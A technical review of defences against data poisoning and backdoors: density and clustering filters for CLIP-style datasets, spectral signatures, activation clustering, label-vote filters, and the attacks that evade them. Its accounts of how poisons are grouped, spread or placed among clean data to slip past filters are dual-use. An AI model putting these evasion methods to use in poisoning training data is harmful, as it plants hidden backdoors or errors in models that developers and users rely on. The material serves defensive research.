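Even with an AUC of 99.86%, most of the highest-scoring pairs can be clean, because clean pairs are so much more common than poisons. That AUC means that, on average, 0.14% of clean pairs score higher than a poison. In a dataset of three million pairs, that is about 4,200 clean pairs, or 14 times the total number of poisons at a 0.01% poisoning rate. A defender therefore could not conclude from a high score alone that somebody had tampered with a pair.

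The ranking is much more useful for cleaning the dataset. Huang and colleagues retrain after dropping the highest-scoring 10% of CC3M, or about 300,000 pairs. An AUC of 99.86% means that, on average, 0.14% of clean pairs score higher than a poison. A poison that survives the cut has about 10% of clean pairs scoring above it, so at most about 1.4% of the poisons can survive, or about four out of 300. The cut also removes about 1,000 clean pairs for every poison.

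The filter did much worse against a clean-label attack on a model with a different image network, ViT-B-16, with an AUC of only 69% to 71%. By the same kind of calculation, an AUC of 70% means that if poisons are rare, at least 22% of them must survive a 10% cut, even in the arrangement most favourable to the defender. Whether the attack then works depends on how many poisons it needs. The drop in AUC is not surprising, since a clean-label poison has a caption that fits its picture, so training is less likely to pull it away from other images of the same thing.

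Removing a fixed 10% of the data also makes less sense as the poisoning rate rises. If 10% of the dataset is poisoned, dropping 10% removes every poison only if every poisoned pair ranks above every clean pair.

### Tests by other researchers

Chen and colleagues compared their own method, CASCADE, with the DAO filter. They poisoned 0.5% of CC3M with nine backdoor attacks, trained or fine-tuned a model on the pairs that each filter kept, and measured accuracy and attack success on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The DAO filter reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 3.7% and average accuracy from 58.9% to 56.1%.

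After filtering, the success rate was zero for BadNets and the clean-label attack. The filter was less effective against ISSBA, which generates a different trigger for each image, and BadCLIP, which was designed for models of this kind. Their success rates after filtering were 10.2% and 11.6%, respectively. The success rate of mmPoison was 8.7% after filtering, but it was only 17.8% without any defence.

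These figures are encouraging for the filter, since they come from researchers who were promoting a rival. But the detection results in the same paper cast doubt on the comparison, because the two detection measures cannot both come from the same scores. Chen and colleagues report that catching every BadNets poison with DAO means flagging only 2.06% of clean pairs. Every poison would then outrank at least 97.94% of clean pairs, so the AUC could not be lower than 97.94%, but they report 95.27%. For Blend, they report that flagging 3.33% of clean pairs is enough to catch every poison, so the AUC should be at least 96.67%, but they report 84.50%.

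This may be because some of the numbers come from elsewhere. On four attacks, Chen and colleagues report AUCs for DAO that match those of Huang and colleagues to the last digit, although Huang and colleagues used ViT-B-16 and Chen and colleagues say they used ResNet-50. The average AUC that Chen and colleagues report for DAO, 92.9%, is therefore not an independent replication. Their results for retrained models may still be sound, but they need checking too.

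*BadCLIP++* (2026), which introduces a new attack, reports that the filter caught 68% to 94% of poisons, depending on the attack. These rates are hard to judge without knowing what share of clean pairs the filter also removed.

### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also ran their filter on the original CC3M, with no poisons added. The highest-scoring examples included images of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These nearly identical images appeared 798 times and made up about 0.03% of the dataset, which is about three times the share an attacker needs for a backdoor.

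There is no sign that anyone planted the cakes, but a model could still have learned to treat some feature of them as a trigger. In *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues worked backwards from a trained model to find a small pattern that produced this effect. They tested the pattern on a publicly released ResNet-50 CLIP model that other developers had trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind. They added the cake caption to the list of ImageNet classes and put the pattern on every image in ImageNet's validation set. The model chose the cake caption for 98.8% of these images.

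This is good evidence that the pattern controls the model, but weaker evidence that the repeated cakes are the cause. A search for a pattern that pushes images towards a chosen caption may succeed even if the training data contained nothing unusual, because neural networks are often vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes. A fair comparison would search in the same way for patterns that lead to ordinary captions. If those patterns had to be much larger or worked much less often, the case for an unplanned backdoor would be considerably stronger.

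The cakes also show why the batches matter. In the full dataset, each cake has 797 near-copies, so with *k* = 16 it lies in one of the densest regions of CC3M. In a random batch of 2,048, it is joined by about 0.6 other cakes on average, and more than half the time by none. A filter looking for sparse regions in the full dataset would probably have kept all of them.

Many of the other examples the filter flagged were not backdoors. Huang and colleagues found that some were placeholder images with mismatched captions. These occur when a web address in the dataset no longer leads to the original picture and the website returns a placeholder instead. The dataset keeps the old caption, which might describe a beach or a football match. Most developers would be glad to lose these examples, but they show that a high score indicates unusual data, which doesn't necessarily come from an attacker.

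They also affect how to read the AUC, because an experiment that adds artificial poisons to CC3M counts everything already in the dataset as clean. If all 798 cakes outranked every artificial poison, they would lower the AUC by about 0.03 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the gap between 99.86% and a perfect score. Placeholders could account for more of the gap, and a developer might reasonably count such "false alarms" as successes.

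### Crowded captions, and text without images

Poisoned pairs whose images have sparse neighbourhoods may have captions with dense ones. Chen and colleagues found that poisoned captions lie close together in CLIP's text representation. This is expected because the attacks they tested make captions by inserting the target class's name into a few templates. Clean captions describe three million different pictures, so they vary much more.

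CASCADE uses this crowding to find poisons. It first selects the 100 pairs whose image and caption seem to fit each other worst. Then it takes the remaining doubtful captions and measures how similar each one is, on average, to the captions of those 100 pairs. For a caption with representation *t* and a reference set *S*, the score is

1 − (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> cos(*t*, *s*),

where cos is cosine similarity. A *low* score marks a caption as suspicious. A filter that removed captions in sparse regions would do the reverse, and could discard unusual honest captions while keeping the attacker's.

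An attacker can make the captions less alike. Chen and colleagues replaced the templates with independently written descriptions of the target and adjusted the trigger to make the images fit their captions better. CASCADE's AUC fell from 98.7% to 93.9%. Because this attack was designed against CASCADE, it is weak evidence of whether the same changes would help poisons evade a density filter on images.

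Huang and colleagues measured density only among images, so separate experiments are needed to show whether it distinguishes poisoned from clean text in language-model training data. As with images, if 0.01% of documents are poisoned, a random batch of 1,024 will usually contain at most one. But a poisoned document would stand out in that batch only if it also lay far from clean documents in the defender's chosen representation. A web page that is ordinary except for a short trigger phrase might remain close to many similar pages. The web is also full of legitimately copied text, such as licences and cookie notices, which could look isolated in a small batch, as the cakes did.

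## Backdoor poisons that form a dense cluster of their own

The filter for CLIP works because a random batch contains few poisons. Someone defending an ordinary classifier usually examines a whole class at a time, which may contain hundreds of poisons. If they share a trigger, the trained network tends to place them close together, so a filter that drops isolated points keeps them. Two defences from 2018 and several later ones look for the cluster instead.

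### How a shared trigger creates a group

Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to 250 pictures of cars and labels them "cat". The network still has to recognise ordinary cars, so only the square tells it which cars to call cats. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training therefore strengthens any feature that responds to the square. To a rough approximation,

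φ(car with square) ≈ φ(car) + *a*,

where *a* is about the same for every poison and grows as the network learns the backdoor.

A shared shift like this doesn't change the distances between the poisons. They are near one another partly because they all started as pictures of cars. Poisons drawn from many classes form a single cluster only if *a* is large compared with the differences between those classes, or if training has also shrunk those differences.

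Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe the same thing as a network assigning one label for two different reasons. It classifies a real cat as a cat because of its cat-like features, and a poisoned car as a cat because of its car-like features and the trigger. In one of their plots, poisons made from handwritten 4s, 5s and 6s lie together, close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s. So the poisons are far from the clean members of the class they are labelled as, but may have many clean neighbours in the dataset as a whole. Both methods therefore examine one class at a time.

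A filter based on the k-distance with *k* = 5 would do badly within the cat class, because the nearest neighbours of a poisoned car are likely to be other poisoned cars. Even if the 250 poisons were spread over as large a region as the 5,000 real cats, and so 20 times more sparsely, their k-distances in ten dimensions would be only about 1.35 times as long. Unusual cats at the edge of the class could easily have longer k-distances than that.

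### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry's method looks for the direction in which a class varies most, and treats the points furthest along it as suspicious. It first trains a network on all the data. For each class it computes the average feature vector, φ̄, and subtracts it from the features of every example. The centred vectors form the rows of a matrix, whose top right singular vector *v* is the direction of greatest spread. Each example then gets the score

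τ<sub>i</sub> = ((φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − φ̄) · *v*)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class and trains a new network from scratch.

Poisons can determine *v* because they are all shifted from the rest of the class in the same direction. If a share ρ of the class lies at a distance *D* from the rest, it adds ρ(1 − ρ)*D*² to the variance in that direction. In one experiment, adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along *v*, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. A lone poison would hardly affect *v*, so spectral signatures could miss it even if it were very far from everything else. A k-distance filter, by contrast, relies on poisons being isolated.

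Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

*D*² ≥ 6σ² / ρ,

where *D* is now the distance between the two group averages and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. When poisons make up 10% of a class, *D* has to be at least 7.7σ, and at 0.5% it has to be about 35σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their own examples seem to fall short of it. If the attacker added 500 pictures to a class of 5,000, the reported shifts in the class average imply distances of about 68 for poisoned planes among birds and 81 for poisoned cars among cats. The theorem would ask for at least 137 and 117. The method still worked at this rate, so the theorem explains why low rates are harder but doesn't say where the method stops working.

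The experiments used CIFAR-10, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. The attacker added poisons equal to 5% or 10% of the target class, which is about 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. The next table shows the eight main runs at the 5% rate, ordered by how well the backdoor worked before filtering.

| Attack success before filtering | Poisons left, out of 250 | Attack success after retraining | Same error in a clean network |
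|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter missed the most poisons where the network had learned the backdoor least well. This fits the explanation above, because *a* is small until the network relies on the trigger. The 57 poisons it missed were too few to bring the backdoor back. The same scoring failed on raw pixels, where the trigger is a tiny part of the variation between pictures.

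The defender needs an upper bound on the number of poisons, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class, poisoned or not. If there are 250 poisons and the bound is exact, it removes 3,750 pictures from the ten classes, of which at least 3,500 are clean, but test accuracy in these runs changed by less than one percentage point. Guessing too low is more dangerous, because a defender who expected at most 100 poisons would remove 150 pictures per class and leave at least 100 of the 250 poisons in the data.

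Others soon reported failures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Two of Tran and colleagues' single-pixel triggers failed to reach about 90% success at the 5% poisoning rate, so the model may have learned the trigger only weakly here too. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisons that have correct-looking labels and features close to those of the target class. The method picked out 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisons, and in most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisons.

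Attackers do not always need poisoning rates this high. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies the method on models of program code, every attack configuration tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues split each class into two groups and then check whether one of them is poison. Their method takes the activations in the network's last hidden layer, reduces them to ten numbers per example, and applies 2-means clustering. This algorithm looks for two centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearer centre. It always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further test.

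"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" proposes three ways to tell whether a class contains a poisoned group. The simplest compares the sizes of the two groups, because clean classes tend to split fairly evenly while a poisoned class splits into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. The third, which takes the most computation, trains a new network without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group. The examples are probably genuine if the network mostly gives them their existing label, and probably poisons from another class if it mostly gives them that class's label.

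On MNIST, the attacker changed a few pixels in the corner of each poisoned digit and labelled it as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, the split correctly identified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. The split was perfect on road signs with 15% or 33% poison. At 10% or less, the road-sign backdoor did not work. The split was also perfect on film reviews with 10% poison, where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

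Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested whether 2-means would split a varied class into its natural subgroups instead of separating poisoned points from clean ones. They merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The split between poisoned and clean points was still 99.9% correct. They suggest this is because the network never had to distinguish a 7 from an 8 once both had the same label, but did have to distinguish a 4 from a 7.

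The tests for deciding which group is poison were less reliable than the split. A class of warning signs with 30% poison divided 29 to 71, but a clean class of 4s divided 30 to 70. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison. Only the test that trains a new network clearly distinguished poisoned classes from clean ones. None of the tests strictly requires trusted data, but a clean sample would help to set the silhouette cut-off. The size test also requires the defender to assume a maximum share of poison.

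Low poisoning rates cause a more basic problem. Suppose a clean class has a bell-shaped spread with standard deviation *s* in its widest direction. Cutting the class in half there reduces the total squared distance by about 0.64*s*² per point. Separating a share ρ of poisons at distance *D* reduces it by ρ(1 − ρ)*D*² per point. The algorithm should prefer to isolate the poisons only if

*D* > 0.8*s* / √(ρ(1 − ρ)).

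This is 2.7*s* when 10% of the class is poisoned, 5.7*s* at 2%, and 25*s* at 0.1%. Like spectral signatures, 2-means relies on a group's effect on the whole class, and a small group has little effect even if it is tightly packed.

### Looking for dense groups

Density-based clustering avoids this weakness by counting neighbours locally. The best-known algorithm, DBSCAN, has two parameters, a radius *r* and a minimum number of points, minPts. A point with at least minPts points within distance *r*, counting itself, is a core point. Core points within *r* of each other belong to the same cluster. A non-core point within *r* of a core point joins that core point's cluster. All other points are outliers.

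In the example with 20 poisons on a line, the 1,000 clean points are one unit apart, and the poisons are 0.01 apart, 100 units beyond the end. With *r* = 10 and minPts = 20, a clean point in the middle has 21 points within that distance, so the clean points form one cluster. Each poison has exactly 20, so the poisons form another. If the attacker removes one poison, the other 19 have only 19 points each, below the minimum, and DBSCAN reports them all as outliers. If those 19 were within 10 units of a clean core point, DBSCAN would add them to the clean cluster.

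A sparsity filter removes points because they have few neighbours. DBSCAN instead uses density to group points, and the defender then needs another reason to reject a group, since clean groups are dense too. In this example, a defender who removed only the outliers would discard 19 poisons and keep 20.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) uses a group's effect on the network as a further reason to suspect it. The method takes the features of every example in a class, compresses them to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep near neighbours together, and clusters them using DBSCAN with minPts = 20 and *r* = 0.8. The radius *r* is measured on the compressed map, where distances may not match those in the original features.

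For each cluster, they return to the full features and compute

β = average features of the cluster − average features of trusted images of the same class.

If the cluster is poisoned, β should contain the effect of the trigger. Guo and colleagues add β to the features of trusted images from the other classes and classify the results with the last part of the network. If enough of these images switch to the class under examination, the detector flags the whole cluster. Unlike activation clustering, this method needs a small set of trusted examples from every class. Guo and colleagues also use these examples to choose the cut-off, setting it so that about 5% of them count as poisoned.

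The detector also flags DBSCAN's outliers, without testing them. It therefore still catches a poison group below the minimum size if the group lies away from the clean clusters, but only by acting as an ordinary filter for isolated points. It would catch the poisons in a random batch of CLIP's data the same way, because a batch usually contains too few of them to form a cluster.

### How the poisoning rate changes the result

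Guo and colleagues compared their detector with activation clustering on MNIST. The table gives the AUC by the share of the target class that was poisoned. The poisons had false labels in the first attack and were clean-label in the second.

| Poison in target class | Activation clustering, false labels | Universal detector, false labels | Activation clustering, clean-label | Universal detector, clean-label |
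|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 56.3% | 94.9% | – | – |
| 5% | 62.8% | 99.4% | – | – |
| 9.6% | 75.7% | 99.9% | 52.8% | 97.2% |
| 13.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 61.0% | 98.7% |
| 25.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| 55% | 0.1% | 100% | – | – |

At a poisoning rate of about 10%, activation clustering did much worse in Guo and colleagues' tests than in the original tests on the same digits. This may be partly because their attacker took poisons from all nine other classes instead of one, which probably spreads them more widely in feature space. Averaged over ten choices of target class, the method caught 9.9% of the poisons at the 5% rate, 39.5% at 9.6% and 79.2% at 13.4%. These averages suggest that it caught nearly every poison for one, four and eight of the ten target classes, respectively, and none for the rest, as expected from the calculation for 2-means.

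At a poison rate of 55%, the poisons are the majority, so the size test flags the clean images instead. At 36%, the poisoned and clean images separated almost perfectly, but the size cut-off was too low and the method flagged neither group. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had tried DBSCAN in 2018 but preferred 2-means because it was faster and more accurate. They tested poison rates of 10% and above, where 2-means is most likely to work.

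In its weakest result in the table, with 2.5% of the class poisoned, the universal detector caught 90.8% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the clean images in that class. On CIFAR-10, with 9.6% to 45% of the class poisoned, it caught 99.6% of the poisons and flagged 0.2% of the clean images. It also worked on a dataset of faces with three different triggers.

But these tests provide little evidence about groups near the minimum size. A 2.5% share is about 150 poisons in an MNIST class, and the smallest group in the reported results, among the traffic signs, had about 60. Whether the detector catches an attack like Eminence, which can succeed with about five images, would depend entirely on how it treats outliers and whether UMAP keeps the five images away from clean clusters. The main experiments also did not include an attacker who knew about the detector.

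### Network traffic and malware

Density-based clustering can also work without learned features if the defender chooses the right inputs. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) defend classifiers that separate malicious from benign network traffic or software. The attacker can submit benign examples containing a trigger but cannot choose their labels. Earlier attempts to apply spectral signatures and activation clustering to the raw inputs of malware classifiers had failed.

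Severi and colleagues reasoned that an effective trigger must use features that strongly influence the classifier. They fitted a decision tree to find the most informative features, and kept 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for malware. Poisons have similar trigger values in these features, so they lie close together when compared on these features alone, even if all their other features differ.

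They then clustered the benign-labelled examples with OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN. OPTICS orders points by the distance needed to reach them from a dense area, so it can find tight and loose clusters in the same data, whereas DBSCAN uses one fixed radius for the whole dataset. The experiments produced hundreds of clusters, sometimes more than 1,000.

The defence assumes that the largest cluster is clean. It trains a model on that cluster and all the malicious examples, measures the model's average error on each remaining cluster, and adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest error. It repeats this until it has accepted 80% of the clusters, and discards the rest. Poisoned clusters should be discarded because a model that has not learned the trigger has high error on them. Rare clean clusters may be discarded too.

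The table shows attack success with and without this filter, for a model of each kind built from decision trees.

| Poisoning rate | Network traffic, no filter | Network traffic, filter | Malware, no filter | Malware, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 21.0% |
| 4% | – | – | 98.7% | 6.2% |
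| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | – | – |

These results show no sign that low rates help the attacker, although each malware figure averages only two runs per attack. The effect on the model's performance varied. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier, was about 98% for malware but between 86% and 97% for network traffic.

Severi and colleagues also tried keeping the suspicious examples but overwriting their most important inputs with values from accepted data. On network traffic, this held attack success to 11% or less, but it gave a higher F1 score than discarding the examples at only two of the five poisoning rates. On malware, it did not help at the same cut-off. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with this defence and 59% without any defence.

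More poisons got through the filter when the attacker generated triggers that resembled ordinary traffic, but those attacks were also weaker. Severi and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about the defence could build the trigger partly from unimportant inputs. The poisons would then be less alike in the inputs that the defender clusters, and might no longer form a group. The researchers expect this to make the attack less successful too, but they did not test by how much.

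## Poisons placed among ordinary points in the input space

Poisons that share a trigger tend to cluster in feature space, even if the attacker doesn't want them to. An attacker who only wants to raise a model's error uses no trigger and can choose where to put every poison. Several research groups have used this freedom to put poisons in regions that a filter treats as clean.

### Five filters and an attack that passes them all

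*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied indiscriminate attacks on a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the flat boundary that has the widest margin. The attacker knows the clean data, the test data and the training method, and adds poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender scores every point with one of five filters and removes the worst-scoring 5% of each class.

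| Filter | Which points it removes | How the poisons pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | Those far from the average of their class | They stay inside the limit |
| Slab | Those far from their class average along the line that joins the two averages | They stay inside the limit |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | They group together, or stay inside an estimated limit |
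| Singular-value | Those that lie mostly outside the main directions of the data | They group together |
| Nearest-neighbour | Those with a long k-distance (*k* = 5) | They group together |

Grouping poisons works because a few points can influence the last three filters. Near-identical poisons give one another short k-distances, as the 20 poisons on a line do. A large enough group also helps determine the main directions of the data. Fitting one member means fitting them all, so fitting the group lowers the training loss more than fitting a lone poison would.

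Koh and colleagues proved that grouping poisons together need not weaken an attack on a linear SVM. If a scattered set of poisons can produce a certain model, then the same number or fewer, placed at just two positions (one per class), can produce it too. Roughly, each poison affects a linear model in proportion to its coordinates, so copies of an average poison can replace several different ones. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that the average of any permitted points is itself permitted. Removing exact duplicates helps the defender little, because the attacker can use slightly different copies that are still close together.

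The centre and slab filters are harder to influence. If 3% of a class is poison, the class average moves by only 3% of the distance between the poisons and the rest. But this stability also lets the attacker work out in advance which positions will pass the filters, and search among them for the most harmful.

The strongest of Koh and colleagues' three attacks used about 124 poisons to raise the test error on Enron, a spam dataset with 4,137 training emails, from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%. Both increases were measured against whichever filter limited the damage most. None of the older attacks they tried evaded the filters.

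The poisons might not have fooled a person. Each is a list of word counts, which need not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

### Extreme in one direction, ordinary in distance

A poison can pass these filters without lying in a dense region of clean data, because a tight group of poisons can be far from any legitimate email. A larger *k* or a trusted sample exposes such a group in one-dimensional data, but may not be enough in many dimensions.

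Suppose clean points vary independently in 100 directions, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical clean point is then about 10 units from the mean (the square root of 100), and two typical clean points are about 14 units apart. A poisoned point placed 10 units from the mean along a single direction is about as far from the mean as a typical clean point, so the density of clean data is about the same at both. It is also about 14 units from typical clean points. But it is 10 standard deviations from the mean along that one direction, where clean points are rarely more than 3 away.

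If that direction is the one that matters to the classifier, the poison can do a lot of harm without lying in a sparse region by any overall measure. A slab filter could catch the poison because it measures points only along one relevant direction. Real data do not vary equally in all directions, so attackers usually have less room than in this example. Still, the example shows that harmful poisons need not lie in sparse regions, whether sparsity is measured by clean or observed density.

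### Beta Poisoning aims for the densest point

*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) presents Beta Poisoning, an attack that aims to place poisons where the class under attack is densest. It estimates that class's density with a kernel method, moves each poison towards the peak, and gives it the label of another class. In an attack on handwritten 4s, a poison blends several real 4s and carries the label "0".

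Poisons placed among the 4s harm a linear classifier because a flat boundary cannot separate them from the 4s around them. The classifier must either make errors on the poisons or move its boundary into the clean data. A more flexible model could fit the poisons in a small region and still classify most of the 4s correctly.

In a two-dimensional illustration, the most harmful position for a single poison was in a far corner, well away from the densest point, as older work on optimal attacks would predict. Even so, Cinà and colleagues found that their attack did about as much damage on MNIST as one that searches for the optimum, and more when the classifier could fit its training data closely. They used pairs of digits, 400 training images and up to 20% poison. Results on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes were similar.

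Here, a filter that removed the sparsest points would be worse than no filter, because it would remove only honest data. In the 100-dimensional example, a poison at the class average is about 10 units from honest points, while honest points are about 14 units from one another. The poison therefore has the shortest distances in the dataset, and the other poisons beside it are even closer to it.

### Corrupting one natural group

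Some attackers want the model to fail on only one kind of input. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another by some measure of distance, such as people of a certain age and occupation in a census table, or photographs for which a network computes similar features. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds examples from this group with a wrong label.

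*Fragile Giants* (2024), a follow-up, distinguishes this attack from a targeted one by its broader aim of causing errors on any input from the group, including unseen ones.

Jagielski and colleagues added 126 poisoned points to CIFAR-10 and produced an error rate of 74% on one subpopulation, while accuracy on everything else stayed close to normal. On a set of face photographs, 29 points raised the error on one subpopulation by 50%. The poisons follow the same distribution as clean inputs from the subpopulation, so they lie among ordinary points, and a density filter can't distinguish them by their position.

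Jagielski and colleagues report that several existing defences fell short. TRIM and ILTM repeatedly remove the examples with the highest error, and SEVER removes examples that have an unusual effect on the gradients. They also tried activation clustering and spectral signatures. TRIM and ILTM probably struggle because once a model has learned the wrong label for a group, the group's correctly labelled members have the high error. Activation clustering and spectral signatures depend on a group's effect on its whole class, and 126 poisons are only about 2.5% of a class of 5,000.

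*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that subpopulations of Adult, a standard tabular dataset, vary widely in their vulnerability to poisoning, even under attacks stronger than label flipping. An average over many subpopulations can therefore hide some that are easy to attack.

### The reply: look at the label

A defender can answer that Beta poisons and subpopulation poisons have ordinary positions in the input space, but their labels are unusual for those positions. A blurred 4 labelled "0" is in the middle of the 4s, so its label differs from those of nearly all its neighbours. Within the class labelled "0", it is far from the correctly labelled points.

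Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed dropping any training example whose label differs from the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours in feature space. In effect, this rule compares the densities of the classes around each example and does not use the overall density there.

They tested it on Feature Collision, an attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen image. To have a plane classified as a frog, the attacker slightly changes pictures of frogs until their features nearly match the plane's. A person still sees frogs, so the labels look correct. When the network trains on these pictures, it moves its decision boundary to put them on the frog side, and the nearby plane ends up on that side too. A second attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space instead of moving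 every poison onto it.

The next table compares Deep k-NN with two filters that look for outliers within each class and with random removal.

| Defence | Feature Collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Convex Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance to class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
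| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

None of the attacks succeeded after filtering with Deep k-NN. Filtering by distance to the class centre did nearly as well against Convex Polytope, which fits the idea that these poisons are outliers among images with the same label. But it removed twice as many clean images as Deep k-NN and missed half of the Feature Collision poisons.

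The defender had an important advantage because the network that computed the features had trained only on clean data. The poisons arrived later, when the developer adapted the network. A developer who trains from scratch on untrusted data has no cleanly trained network to compute features with.

### Labels that fit their surroundings

These results show that a clean-label poison can look correctly labeled to a person even though its label differs from those of most of its neighbors in feature space. In pixel space, the altered frog is still close to the original frog picture, so a vote among its neighbors there would probably keep it.

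There may be no convenient space in which every clean-label poison stands out. Gradient Matching does not require the poisons' features to match the target's, and Deep k-NN did little against it in the EPIC comparison. De Gaspari and colleagues' filter, which did much better, used signals from several depths of the network. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their defence exploits the way two attacks arrange their poisons, and may be less effective against others.

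### When the poisons win the vote

The vote also fails if enough poisons stand together. Suppose a class of planes contains 100 seaplanes that form a group of their own, surrounded by other planes. An attacker adds 150 more pictures of seaplanes with the label "ship". The result depends on *k*:

| *k* | "Ship" labels around a poison | "Plane" labels around a poison | What Deep k-NN removes from the group |
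|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 30 | about 20 | The honest seaplanes |
| 249 | 149 | 100 | The honest seaplanes |
| 400 | 149 | 251 | The poisons |

If *k* is small, the filter deletes the correct examples and so completes the attack. Peri and colleagues say this is avoided when *k* is more than twice the number of poisons, assuming that the other neighbours belong to the class under attack. In their tests with five poisons, the defence began to work well at about *k* = 10. They recommend a *k* of one to two times the size of the largest class, so that the defender doesn't need to know the number of poisons. A much larger *k* removes too much clean data.

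The defence became less reliable when the target's class was less than about 70% of the size of the others, because that class's examples could not always outvote the poisons. Copying the examples in small classes until all classes were equal in size restored nearly perfect protection. Peri and colleagues tested this only where the target belonged to the small class. If the poisons carried the small class's label, the defender would also copy the poisons.

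A large *k* protects the seaplanes only because planes surround them. If they bordered real ships, a larger *k* would add more "ship" labels to the vote. Jagielski and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that models that decide locally, such as mixture models and nearest-neighbour classifiers, cannot be defended against subpopulation attacks. The reason may be that nothing within a group shows which labels are poisoned. A group with 100 "plane" labels and 150 "ship" labels could be 100 clean planes with 150 poisoned points, or 150 clean ships with 100 poisoned points. The defender needs wider surroundings, trusted examples or some other knowledge to tell which labels are right.

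This limits the reply more for some models than for others. By the mixture argument, a model that fits each region using only the points there goes wrong only where poisons are at least close to a local majority, which is also where a local vote starts to match their labels. A linear model can go wrong even if the poisons are a minority everywhere. A local vote can therefore detect more of the poisons from Beta Poisoning, unless the attacker packs them tightly.

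### Defences that remove the densest points

Beta poisons end up tightly packed because they all move towards the same peak. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) proposes four defences based on this. The first reverses the usual density filter and removes points whose average distance to their neighbours is unusually short. Two others remove points labelled as one class that are too close to the average of the other, using either a fixed cut-off or clustering. They use the attacked class's average because the poisons carry a different label and so cannot shift it.

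The last method takes a vote among a point's *n* nearest neighbours and another among its 2*n* nearest, and removes the point if the winners differ. A tight group of *P* poisons can win the first vote and lose the second. But if all the other neighbours have the honest label, this happens only when *n* is roughly between *P* and 2*P*, so the defender still has to guess the number of poisons to within a factor of two.

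The results are for pairs of classes with 20% poison. Recall is the share of poisons that a rule removed, and precision is the share of removed points that were poisons.

| Rule | MNIST recall | MNIST precision | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-10 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short distance to neighbours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed distance to other class's average | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
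| Clustering by that distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Two votes | 100% | 54.5% | 98.0% | 61.9% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisons. The short-distance rule worked best with a cut-off between 3 and 5. Lower values missed poisons, and higher ones removed clean images. The high poisoning rate also makes the group of poisons easier to detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy left attacks designed to evade the new rules to future work.

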